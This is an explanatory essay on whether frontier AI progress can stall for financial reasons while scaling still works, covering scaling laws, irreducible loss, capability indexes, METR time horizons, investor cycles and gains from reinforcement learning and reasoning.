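# Diminishing returns and continued AI improvement: how capital, time and investment cycles affect the pace of model progress

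## The claim and what it rests on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They can write text and computer code, solve mathematical problems and operate other software. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the past decade, these companies have improved each generation by training it with more computing power and data, and by finding ways to use both more efficiently. Costs have risen over that time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a single frontier training run at about $500 million, and of a next-generation run at between $1 billion and $10 billion.

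Rising costs have prompted the argument that AI models keep improving, but each gain costs more, and takes longer to pay for itself, than investors usually accept. Progress could then slow or pause for lack of money while the methods still worked, and an outsider could mistake the pause for a technical dead end. The argument has four premises and two conclusions, some of which could be true while others are false.

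- Premise 1: each further gain in capability needs a larger increase in inputs (computing power, data, research labour) than the gain before it.
- Premise 2: gains continue for as long as the inputs keep growing.
- Premise 3: the inputs take years to arrive, and the money spent on them comes back late.
- Premise 4: investors supply money in waves, and they judge an investment over a shorter period than it needs.
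- Conclusion A: progress can slow or pause for lack of money while the method still works.
- Conclusion B: an outside observer who sees a slowdown cannot infer from it that the method has run out.

Conclusion A draws on all four premises. If premise 1 holds, a developer must raise its budget with every generation to keep up its pace. Under premise 3, it spends that money long before the resulting model earns anything, so outside investors have to cover the gap. Under premise 4, those investors may leave for reasons unrelated to the models. Premise 2 distinguishes this scenario from ordinary technical exhaustion, in which more computing power would no longer produce better models and investors would be right to leave.

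The link between premises 3 and 4 is weak. A developer whose revenue grows as fast as its costs does not depend on investors' patience, so conclusion A would not follow for that company. Models could also keep improving for some time on flat spending if training methods become two to six times more efficient each year, as estimates cited by Bengio and colleagues suggest. The claim that progress will "slow" is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it will "pause".

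Conclusion B is the more modest claim that an observer cannot tell from a curve's shape alone why it has flattened, because a flat stretch has at least two possible causes. It is not a reason to believe that the method still works, and a person who explains every disappointing model by a shortage of funds has made the claim impossible to refute.

### How a model is made, and what the money buys

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave a simplified account of how a model is made. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out the abilities the model has acquired.

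Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections to make the correct tokens a little more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer therefore spends the money mostly on chips, electricity and data, before it has a product to sell.

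In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks the answer; for taste or helpfulness, grading may rely on human judgements. Bengio and colleagues describe the whole stage after pretraining as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive, although artificially generated data has begun to reduce the labour. At this stage, developers pay for people, collections of tasks and reliable ways to grade them, as well as chips.

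Inference is the use of a finished model. Every answer takes some computing, so the cost of inference rises with the number of customers, who also provide the revenue. Reasoning models cost more to run because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. More steps often give better answers, so a developer can get more capability by using more computing for each answer, without training a new model.

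The price of one training run is a poor guide to the cost of improving a model. Bengio and colleagues note that research and development takes up most of the computing budget at AI companies, and much of that work never ends up in a product. A better model also doesn't always need a record-sized run. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 calculations by 2025, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures the company disclosed in December 2026. Premise 1 therefore has to be about all the inputs together, not the size of the final run.

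### Three measures of improvement

Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the test text, so lower is better. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Small differences in loss can therefore accompany very large differences in what a model can do.

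This measure, loss, covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at the time of use does not lower loss either.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* measures finished models by combining many benchmarks, which are standardised tests with scored answers, into one scale for comparing models over time. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. This single score hides differences in specific areas such as software engineering, where Fable scored 167 and Astra 164.

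A model's loss can be a poor guide to its index score. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. IT之家 also gives Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and an index score of 137, while o3, a reasoning model, had a worse loss of 0.902 but a much better score of 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. Anyone who watched only the loss would have concluded that progress had stopped. Money did not cause this apparent standstill, but the case shows how easily an observer can make the mistaken inference that conclusion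 B warns against.

A time horizon expresses an AI model's capability as a length of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays programmers to do a range of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a human about eight hours, according to journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. That figure is how long the tasks would take a skilled person, not how long the model can run.

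The estimates depend heavily on the required success rate. Bengio and colleagues give just over two hours at 50% success for the best systems they cover, and 25 minutes at 80%. The estimates also become very uncertain once a model can do most of the hardest tasks in the set. Timothy B. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

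Investors read these numbers too. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that Wall Street was studying METR's chart for signs that the boom was tapering off or speeding up. Noise in the measurement or a lack of hard tasks might alone affect the supply of money in premise 4.

### What "AI is slowing" can mean

People who say that AI is slowing may be talking about the improvement of models, about adoption by customers, or about spending by the companies that build models and data centres. Each can slow alone:

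- New models may turn out only slightly better than the old ones while customers go on finding uses for what they have and builders go on putting up data centres.
- Hospitals may need three to five further years for approval, integration and training after a diagnostic system has matched doctors in research, a delay that Bengio and colleagues describe, while developers keep improving and spending.
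- A developer may postpone a data centre because borrowing has become expensive, while its researchers still improve models on the chips they own and its sales still grow.

Rising adoption and spending are weak evidence that customers benefit from AI. The Jakarta Post's *Why business leaders are souring on AI* (2026), published in July, describes boards and investors who increasingly doubt that AI will raise productivity soon. It also cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that firms will increase their AI spending by 50% in 2026, to $280 billion. The price per token had fallen by more than 90% in three years, but usage grew so quickly that spending on language models still doubled from 2025. This spending is revenue for the developers, but customers who don't get their money's worth may stop paying.

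Reports often fail to separate these meanings. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the findings of a Stanford University panel of 12 experts, which concluded in November 2026 that scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that computing for frontier models costs too much. The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". The point about data concerns model improvement and bears on premise 2, while the point about payment concerns returns and would support premise 3 even if data were unlimited.

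### Who has argued for it and against it

People who draw opposite conclusions from premise 1 support it. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", a line quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 unit of resources to 10 gives the same gain as going from 10 to 100. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, likewise says that each step in capability needs "multiplicatively more compute". Altman was not worried, because he also held that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". If value grows faster than cost, each step is still worth its cost. Notes from the Circus objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. The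 objection is fair, and it means that premise 1 can be tested only against a named measure, such as loss or an index.

Others have linked costs to investors' patience. In *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, the engineer Sardari treats diminishing returns as a matter of cost rather than a forecast of failure, and argues that economics limits "how long you can fund unprofitable scale". He also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw signs of diminishing returns but still wanted to push scaling hard. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in October 2025 that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or surpasses human thinking.

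Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* pairs Cahn's remark with a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" and feared that this would cause a financial crash. In that scenario, technical progress stalls before investment falls, whereas conclusion A has investment falling first. Bengio called a stall unlikely. The report he chaired is much closer to conclusion A. It states that if the investments fail to produce revenue, "companies may sharply reduce scaling investments", and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially. Further gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

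The case against the claim grew stronger in late 2026. In November, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarised METR's investigation of Anthropic. The investigation found no strong diminishing returns, and capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's published figures that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

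These findings are evidence against the view that progress has already slowed, and they give some reason to doubt premise 1. They have little bearing on premises 3 and 4, because a field can advance quickly and still depend on money that investors may withdraw. Pachocki attributes the acceleration at OpenAI mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation by AI. If he is right, the company committed the money well before the improvement appeared, as one would expect if premise 3 is true.

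## What "diminishing returns" means

For pretraining, researchers have turned the idea behind premise 1 into a formula. They trained models of many sizes, measured the loss of each, and found that the results lay close to a curve:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws, but they only summarise experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating them as local empirical models because the exponent differs between experimental settings.

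Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.050. Their formula had no irreducible term E, although they noted that loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that includes E to more than 400 models. They identified E with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor.

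Hoffmann and colleagues also revised the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute on far less text. Developers had been getting less from their compute than they could because they trained models that were too large on too little text.

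To halve the reducible loss, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/a), where a is the scaling exponent. With a = 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million. A tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of the reducible loss. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left and requires ten times as much additional compute as the first.

Premise 1 therefore holds for loss and compute whenever the exponent is positive. The formula also fits premise 2, at least for pretraining, because loss keeps falling towards E as long as compute keeps growing.

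### How the unknown floor changes the price of a gain

Estimates of how much compute an improvement took depend heavily on E. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for a later model. If a is 0.05 and E is zero, that improvement took (0.91/0.76)^20, or about 37 times the effective compute. If E is instead 0.5, the reducible loss fell from 0.41 to 0.26, which took (0.41/0.26)^20, or about 9,000 times the effective compute.

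OpenAI doesn't know which figure is closer. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki admitting that the data's inherent entropy is unknown. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he does expect future models to reach losses between 0.68 and 0.70, so he must believe the floor is lower. This does little to narrow the range. A floor of 0.65 would raise the multiple to about 30 million.

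The exponent is also uncertain, and it depends on whether the fitted formula includes a floor. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all published exponents are close to 0.05 when researchers fit the curve without one. Adding a floor usually raises the exponent, because a smaller reducible part has to account for the same measured fall in loss. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, with coefficients based on Hoffmann and colleagues' work. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute at an exponent of 0.155, compared with about a million times at 0.05.

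The table gives the increase in effective compute needed to move from 0.91 to 0.76 under each assumption.

| Assumed floor E | Reducible loss before and after | Multiple if a = 0.05 | Multiple if a = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 37 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 9,000 | 19 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.11 | 30 million | 260 |

The multiple of 9,000 is probably too high, since it combines a substantial floor with an exponent that researchers estimated by assuming no floor. But neither exponent comes from OpenAI's test code, so the right-hand column is also only an illustration. Outsiders cannot work out from a published fall in loss how much compute it took.

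More measurements would help less than one might expect. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training results with the standard method, then looked for other parameter values that fitted the same results at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed for a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 in one dataset and 146 in another. Part of the difference arose because the standard method had not found the best fit, but better fitting would not remove all of it. In an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, found similar trouble in one of their three fits, which was flawed and had implausibly narrow error margins.

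### Four curves with one name

The scaling formula relates loss to compute, but investors put in dollars and want revenue back. Three further relationships lie between the dollars and the revenue, and people use "diminishing returns" for all of them.

The formula describes loss per unit of compute for a fixed training method and does not include the cost of computation. The evidence for diminishing returns is strongest for this measure.

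The loss a developer can achieve with a given budget also depends on the price of chips and the efficiency of its methods. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) argues that the C in the formula is an abstract amount of work, and that the practical burden depends on how efficiently developers can do it. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips deliver 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year and that better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times more effective. A constant budget then buys about 3.9 times more effective compute every year. At that rate, a developer could achieve the million-fold increase in about ten years without raising its budget.

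There is no agreed relationship between how far a model's loss falls and how much more capable it becomes. Loss is an average over all tokens, and a valuable ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0 because it has learned arithmetic. The average falls by only 0.003. Pachocki expects smaller gains in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, which would offset some of the rising cost. But he offers no measurements of this relationship, and he acknowledges in OpenAI's post that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

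Capability indexes may not measure intelligence in equal steps either. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the Epoch Capabilities Index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A straight line on such an index may therefore reflect how its designers spaced the scale.

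Investors care most about how much revenue each unit of capability brings in, and loss is the least informative measure of this. A small technical lead may be worth a great deal if customers give the whole contract to the provider of the best model, but it may be worth nothing if every available model is good enough. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call revenue a "singularly important metric" and ask for more research on how it grows with compute.

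A steep rise in revenue can make up for a small reduction in loss from added compute. At an exponent of 0.155, each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the compute bill by about 90 if prices and methods stay the same, so revenue would also have to rise about 90-fold to keep the return on compute constant. Cheaper chips and better methods lower that requirement, and only sales figures can show whether developers meet it. The scaling formula covers only one of the four relationships, so it cannot show by itself that AI investment must fail.

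### Returns that diminish on schedule

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's new model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner took this as support for his view that models gain less and less from extra data. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in a comment on Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* that this was true but not new. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start", he wrote, and developers had used the known rate of decline to plan their models. In a note on his own site, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, he writes that results "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws" would be news.

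A developer can check for this by making its forecast in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* recounts that the company fitted the formula, including an irreducible term, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code, even though returns had diminished across that whole range.

Gwern listed several things that could lie behind a disappointing model:

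- Training may have become unstable.
- Training may have gone normally while the model learned to predict text less well than expected.
- The developer may have lacked the data centres for a real increase in scale. Gwern thought that ten times GPT-4's compute would bring only subtle gains, whereas earlier generations had taken leaps of about a hundredfold.
- The model may predict text as well as expected but score no better on benchmarks.
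- Benchmark scores may rise while users find the model no more useful.

Only a model that trained normally and still learned less than expected would count against the scaling formula. If loss fell but benchmark scores stayed flat, that would suggest lower loss had stopped producing capability. Users' indifference to a more capable model would suggest that capability had stopped producing value. A shortage of data centres would not count against any of these relationships. It is also the case closest to conclusion A, because the developer would lack the input that the formula requires.

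Outsiders will find Gwern's test hard to apply because they rarely know how much compute a model used or what its developer had predicted. Mlodozeniec and Frei's results suggest that even the developer may be able to defend a wide range of predictions. A model could need ten times more compute than one fitted curve implies and still agree with another curve that fitted the earlier data just as well.

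### The case that returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord made the pessimistic argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay from January 2025. He rearranged Kaplan and colleagues' formula to find how much compute a given level of accuracy requires. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, an exponent of 0.05 means that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. In Kaplan and colleagues' graph, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. The graph looks encouraging because both axes are logarithmic, which turns a very shallow curve into a straight line. Ord found the same pattern in OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model, whose accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily only because each step along the horizontal axis multiplied the compute.

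Ord also argued that better algorithms had not changed the pattern. By the estimate he used, each year they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third of what it was, which lowers the constant in the formula but does not change the exponent. But in later work, Fogelson and colleagues cite research showing that much algorithmic progress helps large models more than small ones, which amounts to a better exponent.

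Ord's arithmetic is sound, but the 20th power depends on his choice to measure accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. By his figures, GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3. At an exponent of 0.05, each increase cut the loss by only about a fifth. People who used the models saw much larger improvements than that figure suggests. Ord accepts this, and it is one side of his paradox. He also allows that financial returns might rise quickly even while technical measures scale badly, which could justify the spending. His essay supports premise 1 for loss but leaves open whether the investment pays off.

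Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson applied the same shrinking returns to competition between two developers who each start with $1,000. One keeps its budget constant, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. The developer with the growing budget pulls ahead at first, but their models' losses approach the same floor, so the gap must eventually close.

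With their figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, even though the richer developer is then spending more than 300,000 times as much. With the older exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years instead.

Their result concerns a developer's lead over its rivals and gives no reason to expect progress to stop, since both developers in their model keep improving. It suggests that a lead bought with a large budget loses value over time, which matters to an investor who needs years to recover the money. Among actual models, Gundlach and colleagues found rapid convergence between the best models and those within a fixed price range for users. But when they used parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing, and they call those data inconclusive. They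 are also unsure whether their model applies once developers train with reinforcement learning or artificial data, because such models are no longer approaching a fixed body of human text.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) makes the more dramatic claim that scale alone is no longer the path to artificial general intelligence. Shukla bases this on a plot of training compute against scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The fitted curve rises steeply, then levels off near 95%. At the upper end, each tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points.

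A score with a maximum of 100% has to level off, however well the model is improving. If a model's odds of answering correctly triple with every tenfold increase in compute, a score that starts at 50% will rise to 75%, 90%, 96% and then 99%. The gains shrink from 25 points to about 2, even though the odds triple each time. Scores should flatten near the top of a test whether progress is steady or slowing, so the flattening can't be used to distinguish the two.

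Shukla's method makes the problem worse because it uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that always levels off, and anchors it to only two models. The alternative curves that Shukla names all level off too, so their agreement is not independent support. Shukla also treats 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula it is the exponent for model size. In their fit, the best model size grows as the 0.46 power of compute, so the exponent for compute should be 0.34 × 0.46, or about 0.16, which agrees with the value that Gundlach and colleagues use. The only part of the claim that still holds is that MMLU-Pro has little room left to show improvement.

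An earlier forecast of this kind failed quickly. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. On the same trend, a billion-dollar model would reach about 80% and a trillion-dollar model 90%. CSET noted in the same report that record scores had already passed those figures because users had found better ways to apply existing models, while the forecast considered only larger training budgets.

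### Small gains per step, long gains per task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept that accuracy on short tasks improves by smaller and smaller amounts. They argue that this understates the benefit, because much valuable work consists of many steps in a row. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. The task length that it completes half the time is

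n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At p = 0.99 this gives 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it gives 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up on a short test, multiplies the manageable task length by ten. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. Each model got a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell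 below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from each family.

They also measured how many steps the leading models of 2025 could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, these results would correspond to a step accuracy of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and about 99.95% for Claude, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would account for GPT-5 completing five times as many steps.

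The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that a model never repairs a mistake. The experiment contradicts the first assumption. At a constant accuracy of 99% a model would last 69 turns, so a model that starts near 100% and fails within 15 must be getting worse as it goes. To test one explanation, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the more errors the model made. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. The second assumption makes the formula too pessimistic, since an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can complete longer tasks than the formula allows. The formula explains why long tasks are so sensitive to small errors, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular model will last.

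The running-sum task is also artificial. Sinha and colleagues say success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where a model must choose among many actions and several plans may be correct.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't make compute more productive. If a model's error rate falls in proportion to its reducible loss, doubling the task length by halving the errors takes about 90 times the compute, by Fogelson and colleagues' estimate. Ten times the compute would lengthen the task by only about 40%. Premise 1 still holds in this form. The argument matters because it affects how much a gain is worth. A customer who pays for finished work may care much more about a model that can do tasks twice as long than about one that scores half a percentage point more on a test.

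### Why the answer depends on the metric

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, including all three *Meek Models* authors, later found that the paper's conclusion depended on measuring capability by loss or test scores. They again compared a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays constant. They call a metric "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not.

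In their notation, P(C) is the performance a model reaches with effective compute C, and it never falls as C rises. Both developers start at C₀. After t years, one has a^t·C₀ and the other has b^t·C₀, where b > a > 1. (This a is a growth rate, unrelated to the exponent in the scaling formula.) The metric is meek if P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) approaches zero as t grows, for every such choice of a, b and C₀.

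They proved that any metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same limit. They also proved that, given a mild condition on the smoothness of its growth, a metric without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If it grows at exactly that rate, the gap between the developers' scores settles at a constant. Log log C grows so slowly that almost any unlimited metric that improves noticeably with compute is mighty.

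The same ability can be meek by one measure and not by another. Test accuracy is meek because it has a maximum, but the "number of nines", which counts 99% as two and 99.9% as three, has no maximum and grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. In chess, the share of games an engine wins against humans is meek, since even a cheap phone can now beat any human player. A rating based on games between engines need not be meek, because engines may keep surpassing one another.

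Fogelson and colleagues illustrated this with METR's time horizons. They assumed that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months and stood at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that a developer with a constant budget moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Under these assumptions, the frontier developer has a horizon of about 37 hours by early 2028, and the other developer has one of about two and a half hours. Their models succeed on one-hour tasks about 96% and 69% of the time, respectively. Five years later, the gap in horizons has widened, with the frontier horizon more than 200 times longer than the other, but the gap in success on one-hour tasks has shrunk from 26 percentage points to less than 3.

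The paper describes these as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and frontier models have already exceeded them. Its trend implies a horizon of about three hours for February 2026, below the low end of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month.

Their growth rates also allow a rough test of premise 1 on task length. Task length doubles every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. In their model, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, and spending on compute for the largest training runs grows about threefold. Task length has therefore grown much more slowly than effective compute, as expected under premise 1, but slightly faster than spending, so on that measure returns per dollar have not diminished. The comparison is crude because it combines trends from different studies and leaves out salaries, experiments and the compute used to run the models.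 Some of the growth also came from improvements in chips and algorithms that this spending did not pay for. If those improvements slowed, a developer would have to spend more to keep task length growing at the same rate.

The theorem describes the very long run, but investors have much shorter horizons. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even on a meek metric the gap usually widens before it closes, which may give the leading developer years to earn a return. They also assume that the leader can keep increasing its spending exponentially. Revenue would have to keep up with that spending, so the commercial case for spending more depends on which metrics a company can charge for. In their example, two software engineers use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. As accuracy approaches 100%, this engineer has less reason to pay extra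 for the best model. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and keeps benefiting from better models.

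## How models improve when one input stops paying

A developer that gets too little from additional pretraining can spend its money on something else. Leading developers seemed to be in this position in late 2024, amid reports about OpenAI's disappointing Orion model. That December, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that over the past year these developers had released smaller models that performed surprisingly well, but no larger models that were dramatically better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, outperformed the company's previous top model on several benchmarks.

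Developers have at least five ways to raise capability on a fixed pretraining budget. Better training data and better algorithms lower the loss that a given amount of compute achieves. Reinforcement learning and additional inference compute leave the loss unchanged but make the finished model more capable. AI systems can also help with research on any of these. If enough of these methods work, flattening returns to pretraining will not stop progress overall, although they also cost money.

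### Equal loss, unequal capability

The clearest evidence comes from models with almost the same pretraining loss. In December 2026, Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI and Anthropic models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
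|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

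OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was trained with reinforcement learning and scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss. Its successor, o3, gained another 6.5 points while the loss barely changed. Anthropic released three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. The larger of the two gains from one model to the next, 7.6 points, came with Claude 3.7, the company's first reasoning model.

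GPT-4.5 improved through pretraining, the older method. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scored 10 points higher, so pretraining still produced some gains. But it scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a lower loss. Part of its gain over GPT-4o may have come from improvements OpenAI made to the rest of its training in the nine months between the two releases.

In 2026, when pretraining had begun to improve quickly again, models with nearly equal losses still got different scores. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December, had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4.

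Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, so the scores don't rank the companies reliably. Kaplan also notes that a developer can make its measured loss look worse without harming the finished model, such as by changing how the size of the adjustments declines near the end of pretraining. Differences of a few thousandths may therefore mean little, but such an error could hardly explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1. If 0.028 of loss corresponds to 10 points, as the GPT-4.5 comparison suggests, the measurement would have to be wrong by about 0.04.

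The gains from reasoning still depended on pretraining. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's post that GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, writing out intermediate steps, and that this motivated the company to develop the ability further. On this account, reinforcement learning made better use of an ability that pretraining had produced. If a developer never improved the underlying model, further reinforcement learning might bring smaller and smaller gains, although Kaplan's figures don't show where the limit lies.

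A cheap model may also get some of its ability from an expensive one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by Understanding AI, claimed that Anthropic had trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data and help grade answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one has little commercial reason to sell the large one at a much higher price. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its earlier Opus model and $15 for Sonnet.

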